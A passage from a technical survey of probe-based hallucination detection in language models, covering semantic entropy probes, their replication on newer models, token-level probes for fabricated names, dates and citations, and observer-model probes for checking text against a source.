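4. They fit an L2-regularised logistic regression that predicts the label from the saved hidden state.

When the probe is in use, the model writes only one answer. The probe reads the hidden state at one token position in that answer and returns the probability that the semantic entropy is high.

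Kossen and colleagues chose the threshold with a rule from regression trees, which minimizes the total squared distance between each training question's entropy and the average entropy on its side of the threshold. For four questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 2.1, this total is 0.225 if the split falls in the middle, 1.68 if it falls after the first question and 1.26 if it falls after the third, so the threshold lies between 0.3 and 1.5. A simpler rule that puts half the questions on each side worked almost as well. For sentence-length answers from Llama-2-70B, they also dropped training questions with entropy between the 55th and 80th percentiles, which helped slightly.

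The experiments tested probes on hidden states at two positions: the last token of the prompt and the last token of the finished answer, just before the end-of-text marker. Probing the prompt takes even less compute, because a system could decline to answer without generating any tokens.

None of these steps uses reference answers. Kossen and colleagues took their questions from four question-answering datasets, but they needed the reference answers only to train the accuracy probes used for comparison and to test both kinds of probe. They point out that any unlabelled questions would work. This could matter in specialised fields, where checking thousands of answers requires experts.

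The drawback is that the label applies to the question rather than to any one answer. In the sotorasib example, the model's most probable answer might well be KRAS G12C, which is correct. If the entropy of 0.90 is above the threshold, the probe will still learn to flag that answer.

### Whether the probe reads entropy

Kossen and colleagues tested probes on short answers from Llama-2 7B and 70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini. Probes that read the hidden state at the end of the answer predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Scores were generally higher for later layers. They were slightly lower when the probes read the end of the prompt, so much of the information about how widely the answers will vary in meaning is present before the model begins to answer.

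Kossen and colleagues also tested Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B on one-sentence answers, which were about 100 characters long instead of 15. The probes still worked, but the best layers were more often in the middle. They suggest that the last layers mainly predict the next token, which in a full sentence often depends more on grammar than on the fact in question.

Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where the probe for Llama-2-7B did very well even on early layers. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. If the answers fall into only two groups, their entropy cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the entropy for open questions can reach 2.30. A probe could therefore score well just by distinguishing yes-or-no questions from open ones, and Kossen and colleagues consider this the likely reason.

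To rule out such shortcuts elsewhere, they changed the information available to the model while keeping the question the same. TriviaQA supplies background passages that make the answer easy to find. Adding them to the prompt cut Llama-2-7B's average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though its training data included no prompts with passages.

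This is good evidence that the probe does more than recognise types of question, but the experiment lacks a control with an irrelevant passage. Besides supplying the answer, the passage makes the prompt longer and changes its format, and those changes alone might lower the probe's score. Kossen and colleagues also report that the passages raised accuracy from 26% to 78%, which is puzzling because elsewhere they give the same model an accuracy of 64.8% on short TriviaQA answers without passages.

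### The comparison with accuracy probes

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues detected wrong answers about as well as their accuracy probes, even though the entropy probes were trained without reference to the correct answers. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points out of 100 in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of entropy probes, depending on the model and answer length.

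On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probes did better in every setting. Their average lead was 10.5 points with Mistral-7B, 9.9 with Phi-3 Mini and 7.7 with Llama-2-7B. The smallest lead was 2.2 points, in one of two settings with Llama-2-70B. On Llama-3-70B's sentence-length answers, the lead was 6.2 points.

Kossen and colleagues describe this transfer test in two incompatible ways. According to the captions of their layer-by-layer charts, they trained each probe on three of the four datasets and tested it on the fourth. According to their main text and appendix, they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three. The appendix specifies that its description applies to the tables and bar charts, so the leads above probably come from training on a single dataset. That is a hard test for an accuracy probe, which can easily learn something peculiar to that dataset. The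 size of the lead may not carry over to a probe trained on a broad mixture of questions, which a developer would be more likely to build.

There are two main explanations for the entropy probes' lead over accuracy probes. The first is that semantic entropy may be easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world and on noisy labels. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes predicted entropy better than accuracy probes predicted accuracy, which supports this explanation. But the support is weaker than it seems, because a target can also be easy to predict when it follows the form of the question, as the yes-or-no questions show. The second explanation is that accuracy probes learn shortcuts that work in one dataset but fail in others, such as which subjects a model handles well.

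The fitting method may also have contributed to the entropy probes' lead over the accuracy probes. For the averaged results, Kossen and colleagues concatenated the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, so a probe for Llama-2-7B has 20,480 weights. They fitted these weights on about 2,000 examples with the default penalty, which Lee and colleagues found too weak for accuracy probes in their own tests. The choice of layers is a less likely cause. For Llama-2-7B, the entropy probes used layers 28 to 32 and the accuracy probes used layers 18 to 22, but the entropy probes also did better when Kossen and colleagues compared the two kinds layer by layer.

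### Errors the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy of those answers is 0. A perfect entropy probe would then report low entropy, and a system relying on it would not flag the error. Farquhar and colleagues target arbitrary errors and explicitly exclude consistent ones, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

TruthfulQA is full of such misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy computed from five sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones on this dataset with an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the hidden states. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (0.115 against 0.060), but the two distributions overlapped heavily. The answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, whereas Kossen and colleagues used 1. A lower temperature tends to hide disagreement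 between answers, which may have made the result somewhat worse.

The problem also occurs on ordinary trivia questions, which aren't chosen to mislead. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, plotted semantic entropy for Qwen3-4B on such questions. Many had an entropy of zero, and the model answered some of these correctly and others wrongly. An accuracy probe gave them a range of risk scores, which were often higher for the wrong answers. This matters less for Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, where sampled entropy beat the accuracy probe on the same trivia questions.

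Ten identical answers always give an entropy of 0, but an entropy probe returns a probability, so it can give different scores to two questions whose sampled entropy is 0. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, suggest that this smoothing partly explains why a related probe sometimes beat the sampled measure used to train it. Smoothing can help only if the hidden state of a confidently wrong answer resembles that of an uncertain one.

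The two kinds of probe miss different errors, so combining them should help. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues fed both scores into a small logistic regression. This raised the AUROC on TriviaQA, averaged over four models, to 0.82, from 0.80 for the accuracy probe alone and 0.75 for the entropy probe alone. On BioASQ and on MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions, the combination beat the better single probe by 0.01 or less. Gains that small could be due to chance, since there were about 150 test questions per model and dataset. The combination also requires correctness labels, which the entropy probe alone does not.

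### Whether the 2024 results replicate

Three comparisons from 2026 retrained entropy probes on newer models. Phillips, Wu and colleagues used seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 4,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions per dataset. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues used four models of similar size and 1,000 questions per dataset, divided between training, setting thresholds and testing. Both groups read the last token of the prompt. The third comparison is that of Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who tested many kinds of detector on Llama-3.3-70B. These are the AUROC scores for finding wrong or unsupported answers, with SAPLMA as the accuracy probe in the last six rows:

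| Dataset and models | Entropy probe | Accuracy probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, seven models | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU (open-ended questions), seven models | 0.628 | 0.679 |
| TriviaQA, four models | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ, four models | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA, four models | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| HaluEval, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.52 | 0.75 |
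| Legal questions, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| HaluBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The first five rows broadly support the 2024 results on familiar data, but are less favourable to entropy probes. These probes do clearly better than chance without correctness labels, but accuracy probes are usually a little better. In the seven-model comparison, the accuracy probe scored higher than the entropy probe on TriviaQA for every model except Ministral-8B. The gap was wider on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, many of which require reasoning. A model can repeatedly reason to the same wrong answer, which would leave little disagreement for an entropy probe to predict.

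Hussain and Kantarcioglu report results that look much worse, with scores from 0.49 to 0.67. Their own entropy probe, a small neural network that reads four layers, scored between 0.50 and 0.62. They conclude that entropy probes provide no reliable signal on freely written answers.

Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. Four of the six datasets supply ready-made answers, but semantic entropy describes the answers a model would write itself. When a dataset pairs a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, both have the same entropy, so even a perfect estimate of it would score 0.5. Only RAGTruth and HaluBench contain freely written answers. The accuracy probe also failed on RAGTruth, so that result is little evidence against entropy probes in particular. The strongest evidence against them comes from HaluBench, where the entropy probe scored 0.67, which is above chance but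 far below the accuracy probe's 0.91.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also leave unclear how they obtained their entropy labels. They say they used ten random samples per question, but also that every generation pass chose the most probable token at each step. That would produce ten identical answers and an entropy of 0 for every question, leaving a probe nothing to learn. Their table of resource requirements lists the method as needing labels, although its main attraction is that it needs no correctness labels. Until someone clears up these points, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's scores are weak evidence against the method of Kossen and colleagues.

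More importantly, none of the three comparisons retests entropy probes against accuracy probes on unfamiliar datasets, where Kossen and colleagues found that entropy probes had a large lead. The evidence for that lead still comes from their own experiments with models from 2023 and 2024. For questions like those in the training set, an accuracy probe is the better choice if labels are available.

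### Successors

Later researchers have mostly kept the method and changed what counts as the same answer. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies it to computer code, where two programs can look different but do the same thing. It groups programs by behaviour using symbolic execution, which analyses a program with symbols in place of particular inputs, and then trains probes at the same two positions as Kossen and colleagues. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) computes entropy labels for a model that searches the web before answering. The model's answers can then also differ because a search found too little or returned conflicting evidence, so high entropy no longer indicates only gaps in the model's knowledge.

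*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses entropy probes to find answers that retrieved documents do not support. An earlier detector, ReDeEP, scored how much a model relied on the retrieved text and how much on knowledge stored in its feed-forward networks. SEReDeEP recalculates both scores with entropy probes. The new stored-knowledge score is the change in the probe's output from just before a feed-forward network to just after it. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% higher than ReDeEP's. The method applies probes to individual tokens, including those of the retrieved text. Kossen and colleagues tested probes only at the end of the prompt and the end of the answer, so their results don't establish what an entropy score means at other tokens.

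Another way to save computation is to sample fewer answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics and stops sampling once the estimate is good enough. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) adapts the idea of a probe to speed up text generation, predicting the probability of a meaning from hidden states.

Semantic self-distillation, a successor by Phillips, Wu and colleagues, predicts the whole distribution of likely answers instead of a single high-or-low score. During training, the language model writes 32 answers to each question, and a separate model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. A small neural network then learns to predict, from the last token of the prompt, where those vectors will fall. It predicts a mixture of up to ten bell-shaped clusters, and the spread of the mixture is the uncertainty score. The method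 needs no correctness labels or entailment checks.

This probe scored 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU at detecting wrong answers, below the ordinary entropy probe on both. When Phillips, Wu and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, using three of the models, its score fell by only 0.04 to 0.05 on average. They did not test the older probes this way.

Unlike a single entropy score, the predicted spread can also be compared with a particular answer. For most models, the method could distinguish an answer to the question from an answer to a different question with an AUROC above 0.95. It was much worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62. A wrong answer that the model often gives falls well within the predicted spread, so this check misses the same repeated errors as semantic entropy.

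## Flagging fabricated names, dates and citations in long text

Accuracy probes and semantic entropy probes usually give one score to a whole answer or to the question that prompted it. If a 600-word biography has the right birthplace but an invented doctoral supervisor, a single score doesn't show the reader which detail to distrust. Obeso and colleagues train probes that score every token of a long answer. In this section, "hallucination" means a name, date, citation or other detail that is false or that a web search cannot confirm.

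### Why entities and not claims

Earlier systems for checking long text, such as SAFE and FActScore, use a language model to break the answer into short standalone claims, then look for evidence on each one. For example, the sentence "Born in Warsaw in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes", from an answer about Marie Curie, yields claims such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes". These are easy to check, but neither appears word for word in the answer. A token-level probe needs a label for every token, and if one of these claims were false, it would be unclear which of the original tokens to mark as wrong. The system also can't extract a claim until the sentence ends. Obeso and colleagues add that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches.

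One approach is to label entity spans, such as "Warsaw" or "1867". An entity span has clear boundaries, so its tokens can take its label, and a probe can score the whole span as soon as the model has written the last token. The approach relies on most false claims containing a wrong name, number or date.

Obeso and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on a model's token probabilities. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh et al. (2025) tested uncertainty scores on 17 models and found that scores built on single-token probabilities flag too many entities. Scores that took context into account did better but still fell short. Their dataset, *HalluEntity*, marks the false entities in 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, which are enough to test a detector but very few for training one.

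### Labels from a model with web search

To get more training text, Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual detail. These prompts often got vague answers, so they wrote LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. Most of its prompts come from 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions on each. The rest ask about 500 notable people, about 1,000 research topics on which the answer must give references, and 500 landmark US court cases. Less famous cases worked badly because the models often refused to answer, which left almost nothing to label.

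Every prompt ends by asking for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible. This gives the annotator more to label, but it probably also produces more errors than ordinary questions would. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found a similar effect for references. In models trained to follow instructions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation was 34% for a plain question, 45% when the prompt asked only for a longer answer, and 74% when it asked for at least two citations. A probe's precision will therefore look better on this kind of text than in everyday use.

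The model under study writes one answer to each prompt, with little randomness and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which can search the web, then lists the entities in the answer and labels each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". It is instructed to mark the shortest span that contains each entity and to check that the entity is correct in its sentence, so a real year attached to the wrong event counts as an error.

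Obeso and colleagues count details labelled "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated. This is sensible for citations, because a paper that no search can find probably does not exist. But for the birth year of an obscure person, the label may only mean that no web page gives the year. A probe trained on these labels therefore learns, in part, to flag details that are hard to verify.

The annotating model can hallucinate too. It might report a wrong figure for an investment by Accel Partners when the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. Software therefore discards any span that does not match the answer word for word.

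In LongFact++ answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining spans had a median length of 5 tokens, and 90% had 13 or fewer. Dates, people and organisations were the most common types. A random sample includes "Justice Scalia", "43.5 meters" and "Psychological Science, 19(11), 1172-1178".

### What errors in the labels do

A human annotator checked 50 spans by web search and agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The check covered only spans Claude extracted, so it doesn't measure how many errors Claude missed.

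Obeso and colleagues tested the labelling pipeline on planted errors. They had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation and insert subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. Across 100 passages, the pipeline caught 729 of 904 planted errors, a recall of 80.6%. It also flagged 15.8% of the entities from unchanged text. Claude correctly labelled every planted error it extracted, so all 175 misses were details it had not extracted.

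These overlooked errors do modest harm in training. Their tokens count as ordinary text, so training pushes the probe to score them low, but ordinary text has only a tenth of the weight of labelled entities. The long-text tests leave out overlooked errors because they score only the entities that Claude extracted, so a recall of 72% means the probe caught 72% of the errors Claude noticed.

Correct entities that Claude wrongly flags are a bigger problem for the measured scores. Suppose 40 of every 100 extracted entities are fabricated. Claude flags all 40, but also flags 15.8% of the 60 correct ones, or about 9.5. The "hallucinated" class then has 49.5 members, 19% of which are correct. A perfect probe would rank the other 81% above every supported entity but could not distinguish the wrongly flagged ones from supported ones, so its measured AUROC would be 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.90.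 If only 20 of every 100 entities were fabricated, the ceiling would be 0.81.

The best probe scored an AUROC of 0.93 on LongFact++. If label errors were random and occurred at the measured rate, even a perfect probe could reach that score only if nearly half of the entities were fabricated. The false-flag rate may be lower on real answers, although Obeso and colleagues expect facts from Wikipedia to be easier to verify than most. More likely, the label errors are not random. Claude will often fail to confirm a true but obscure detail, and the probe may score the same detail highly because the model was unsure of it. The test would then count a false alarm as a success. Label noise can therefore raise the measured AUROC as well as lower it, and the audit does not show which effect is larger.

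Obeso and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, label 224 of the test answers. With its labels, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for the Llama-3.1-8B probe and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the Llama-3.3-70B probe. So the probes have not just learned the quirks of Claude Sonnet's labels, though two models from one company could easily share a bias.

### Training when one token carries the error

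The labels describe whole spans, but the probe scores tokens. Suppose an answer says "born in 2002" about someone born in 2001. The tokens "born", "in" and "20" are all fine, and only the final "02" is wrong. If training demanded a high score on all four tokens, it would teach the probe to object to correct text. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two terms in the loss:

loss = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ·BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, maxᵢ∈ₛ pᵢ)

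BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same loss that trains accuracy probes but without the penalty on large weights. The token-wise term on the left covers every token i in the answer, where yᵢ is 1 if the token lies in a hallucinated span and 0 otherwise. The span-maximum term on the right covers each labelled span s and uses only the highest token score in it.

Suppose the year in "born in 2002" is wrong, and the probe gives the phrase's four tokens scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token-wise term is 2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32, and almost all of it comes from the low scores on the three harmless tokens. The span-maximum term is only 0.11, because one token has a high score. If the year were correct and the span supported, the same scores would give a span-maximum term of 2.30. This term is therefore small for a hallucinated span when at least one token scores high,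 but small for a supported span only when every token scores low.

During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting the loss from the token-wise term to the span-maximum term. The token-wise term comes first because it gives every token a target, which brings the probe to a reasonable starting point. The span-maximum term adjusts the probe using only one token per span, and at the start of training the choice of that token is close to arbitrary. In the token-wise term, the weight wᵢ is 10 inside labelled spans and 1 elsewhere, because ordinary tokens greatly outnumber entity tokens.

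When ω reaches 1, the token-wise term drops out and the loss no longer penalizes high scores on text outside the labelled spans. The tests on long answers would not reveal any resulting false alarms, because they also exclude that text.

### LoRA probes

A linear probe can use only what the model already computes, while a LoRA probe also alters the model slightly to make errors easier to detect from its hidden states. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while B and A at a rank of 16 have about 131,000 in total. Obeso and colleagues add LoRA matrices to every layer before the probe and train them together with the probe's weights.

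The adapters change the hidden states that the model uses to write, so they can also change what it writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ)·(probe loss) + λ·(penalty)

The better of their two penalties is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the adapted model, q, and those of the original, p. At each position it equals Σ q·log(q/p), which is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the original model gives one word 90% and another 10%, a shift to 87% and 13% has a divergence of 0.005, and a shift to 74% and 26% has one of about 0.10. The other penalty is the ordinary next-word prediction loss on the training text.

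These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answer to the original model's, and MMLU is a broad exam benchmark.

| Probe | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 50% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, next-word penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
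| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

Obeso and colleagues recommend the strong KL penalty, which preserves nine-tenths of the probe's gain over the linear probe and leaves the model's answers as good as before. But most of their LoRA results, including the main scores, come from the weak next-word penalty, with which the adapted model lost about two-thirds of its comparisons. For the 8B model, switching to the KL penalty barely weakens detection. A developer could also generate the answer with the adapters off and run it through the model again with them on, which would require an extra pass.

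Some of the changes the adapters made were not harmful. With a weak penalty and the probe on the last layer, an adapted Llama-3.3-70B gave the wrong name for a referee but added that it could not confirm the answer. The original model confidently gave a wrong name. This is one of a handful of examples that Obeso and colleagues call anecdotal.

### Scores on long answers

For the main experiments, Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. About 22,000 were long answers and 3,000 were short answers to trivia questions. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by recall at a 10% false positive rate.

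| Test text | Llama-3.1-8B, linear | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | Llama-3.3-70B, linear | Llama-3.3-70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.85, 59% | 0.89, 68% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| LongFact++ | 0.87, 62% | 0.90, 71% | 0.89, 70% | 0.93, 78% |
| HealthBench | 0.86, 58% | 0.90, 68% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.92, 76% | 0.97, 91% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| MATH | 0.85, 57% | 0.88, 69% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

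On long answers, the adapters add 0.03 to 0.04 to the AUROC and catch another 6 to 10 of every 100 hallucinated entities. None of the study's sampling and entropy baselines exceeded an AUROC of 0.76 on these answers. Scores are highest on trivia, but that test leaves out the questions the model answers inconsistently.

The probes did as well on HealthBench, a set of medical questions not used in training, as on LongFact, so a change of subject does little to reduce their performance. But the same annotator labeled both sets of answers with the same instructions, so this result doesn't rule out that the probes have learned to predict what Claude will fail to confirm.

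MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, is better evidence on that point. Its labels come from comparing the final answer with a known solution, without web search. The solutions contain no entities in the usual sense, and Obeso and colleagues score each solution by its highest-scoring token. The linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B still reached an AUROC of 0.86, although neither the subject nor the kind of error appeared in its training data. Because any token can set the score, frequent false alarms on ordinary text would have ruined this result, so the loss term that drops out late in training seems to matter less than it might. However, longer solutions have more tokens that could score high, and harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length alone could account for part of the AUROC.

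Obeso and colleagues repeated the long-answer test on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, training the probes on only 2,000 of each model's own answers. On LongFact, the linear probes scored between 0.82 and 0.85 and the LoRA probes between 0.87 and 0.89. Apparently, a few thousand labelled answers are enough to get most of the benefit. The probes performed similarly across types of entity, such as dates, people and organisations.

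### Training on short answers or on bare statements

Labelling a long answer takes many web searches, while a trivia answer only needs to be compared with the known answer. If probes trained on trivia worked on long text, a developer could skip most of those searches. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On LongFact, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes on TriviaQA.

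Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the data. A trivia answer has one entity to score, usually soon after the question, while a long answer has dozens, some deep in a list or a reference. Many of these are details the model has only partly learned. Long training text includes easy cases like those in trivia as well as hard ones that trivia rarely contains.

Naboulsi found a much larger gap when going from bare statements to citations. A linear probe trained on Tülu-3-8B's hidden states for 4,026 true and false statements from two question sets had an AUROC of 0.947 on held-out statements. On 4,587 citations that the same model had written, 2,363 of them fabricated, it scored 0.434. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625 on the citations, so the statement probe was no better than chance. No layer gave more than 0.528, so the choice of layer does not explain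 the failure.

A probe of the same kind trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations from questions outside its training set. The hidden states therefore contained information about fabrication that the statement probe could not use. Naboulsi averaged the hidden states over all of a citation's tokens, so the probe scores the reference as a whole and cannot identify a wrong year or author.

This result also depends heavily on how the citations were labeled. Lookup in bibliographic databases and a database of court opinions agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because the databases don't contain every real work. A language model with web search therefore checked every citation that the databases had not confirmed. A citation to a real work counted as real even if it gave the wrong year or venue, whereas Obeso and colleagues would mark the wrong year as an error.

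Naboulsi tried to rule out that the citation probe was only detecting hard questions. A second probe, trained to predict how often the base model offered any citation, separated real from fabricated citations with an AUROC of just 0.522. But a third of the questions asked for work that does not exist, and a probe could score well by recognising those questions. The difficulty measure is too coarse to exclude this, because it came from only four answers per question. Comparing real and fabricated citations within the same answer would be a stronger test.

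### Finding the items in live text

On long answers, Obeso and colleagues calculate AUROC over spans that Claude has already marked. A live system has no such marks, so it must also find where each item begins and ends. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use two probes for this. The localisation probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same item as the token before. The classification probe then uses the hidden states across the whole item to estimate the probability that the item is false. Both are small attention networks instead of linear probes. The estimate comes slightly later than with a token-level probe because the item has to be complete.

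Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained the probes on Gemma-3-12B's answers to LongFact++ prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the answers using web search. The team widened the target from individual names and dates to any span that makes a single checkable claim, and the average answer had about 64 such spans. They report that splitting the task in two was critical to making the probes reliable.

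The classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on spans marked by Gemini. In live use, the probes had to find the spans themselves, and they ran on a later version of the model that had been trained further to correct its errors. At a fixed threshold, the system had 85% precision and 56% recall when it inserted corrections into the answer as the model wrote, and 88% precision and 61% recall when it kept them separate. It therefore missed about four in ten hallucinations. Precision would be lower on text with fewer errors.

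Gupta and Buscaldi do both jobs in one step by tagging every token as the start of a hallucination, the continuation of one, or safe text. They left claim-level probes out of their comparison because a single score for a claim cannot be mapped onto separate tokens. Liang and Wang, in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, still focus on entities but change the loss. They combine token scores in a softer way than taking only the maximum over a span, and they use focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the probe already classifies well.

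### False relations between real things

A detector that only checks whether each name or date exists would miss the error in "NeXT bought Apple in 1997." The companies are real and the year is right, but Apple bought NeXT. Obeso and colleagues consider errors of this kind the main limitation of their method.

Citations can fail in the same way. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes published references that pair an invented title and authors with the identifier of an unrelated paper. In one article on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. A probe might well flag the invented title, but someone who looked up only the identifier would find a real paper.

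The labelling instructions cover some false relations, because they require each entity to be right in its context. In "born in 2002", for example, the year is wrong only because of the person it is linked to. Marking a single date or name can capture that kind of error, but when the mistake lies in a verb or a stated cause, Claude sometimes marks a whole phrase instead. One such span attributes the US Senate's failure to ratify an agreement to Senator Henry Jackson's opposition. Jackson and the Senate are real, but the claim that his opposition prevented ratification may be false.

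Phrases like this are a minority of the labels, and Obeso and colleagues do not score them separately. A probe could in principle detect them, because by the time the model has written "Apple" in the NeXT sentence, the hidden state can also contain information about the buyer and the verb. To do so, the probe would mainly need training examples in which only the relation is wrong, and a rule for which tokens to label.

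Work on other kinds of text has dealt with this by checking units larger than a single token. *HaloProbe* (2026) detects objects that a model mentions in an image description but that are not in the image, and it extends to relations by scoring pairs of objects instead of tokens. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns a long answer into a graph that links facts through shared entities, so that statements several paragraphs apart can be compared without a probe. This method beat existing baselines on text from several models, but because it checks the whole graph, it cannot stop the model from finishing a false sentence.

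Reasoning errors are even harder to assign to a span. If an early step in a long solution is wrong, every later step can follow correctly from it and still be false. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats hallucination as a condition that develops during the reasoning, and uses hidden states to score both the current step and everything up to it. An entity probe might flag the first wrong number, as the MATH results suggest, but its score for a later number doesn't establish whether the argument as a whole has already failed.

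## Reading a second model's hidden states to check text against a source

A business that uses a closed model such as GPT-4 can't probe that model's hidden states, but it can pass each finished answer to an open model and probe that one. The open model acts as an observer, processing the source, the question and the answer in one forward pass without generating any text.

One probe can check text from any writer, and switching to a new writer doesn't necessarily make the probe useless. However, this method requires loading and running a second model, the observer. *Grounding Probes* measured 60 milliseconds per answer for an observer with 3 billion parameters and 198 for one with 14 billion, on an Nvidia A100. The probe also depends on the observer's exact settings. When the observer's numerical precision differed between training the probe and using it, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

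In this section, "hallucination" means text that the supplied source does not support. The exception is the cross-model test by Obeso and colleagues, which uses no source. There, "hallucination" means false details.

### Early probes for text with a source

In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on three kinds of writing that must follow a supplied text: news summaries, dialogue replies based on a given sentence, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Llama-2-13B wrote the answers. Three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to make each answer faithful, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators marked it.

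A linear probe on one token can miss information held at earlier tokens. CH-Wang and colleagues therefore also tried attention pooling, which takes a weighted average of all the answer's hidden states so far:

h̄ᵢ = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

Both sums run from the first token of the answer to the current token i. The vector q has the same length as the hidden state and is trained together with the probe's weights. If the products q·h for three tokens are 0, 1 and 2, their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the tokens get 9%, 24% and 67% of the weight. The probe then applies the usual weighted sum and sigmoid to h̄. To score a whole answer, it pools over every token.

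The table gives F1 scores for whole answers. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The last column gives the scores for a combination of attention-pooling probes from all layers.

| Text | Tuned random guessing | Expert annotator | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

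Random guessing scores well on dialogue because 70% of those replies contained a hallucination, so 0.94 is less impressive than it looks. The probes' win over the expert may partly reflect the original annotators' habits, since the annotators agreed with each other only moderately and the probes had learned from thousands of their labels. The expert could study the same labels but probably picked up fewer of those habits.

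The probes transferred poorly from one task to another, but detection did not depend much on which model read the text. CH-Wang and colleagues ran the 13B model's answers through Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, trained new probes on those models' hidden states, and found no statistically significant difference in detection. Although they presented this as a test of model size, it tested whether probes on one model's hidden states can detect hallucinations in another model's text.

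### A separate reader as the main design

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) detected hallucinations using only an observer, a second model that reads the text. A linear probe read the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. They took 1,000 examples from each of two news-summary collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and had a GPT-4.1 model write either a faithful sentence or one with an invented detail. They also made ContraTales, 2,000 short stories in which the last sentence may contradict the opening. For example, a bald character goes for a haircut.

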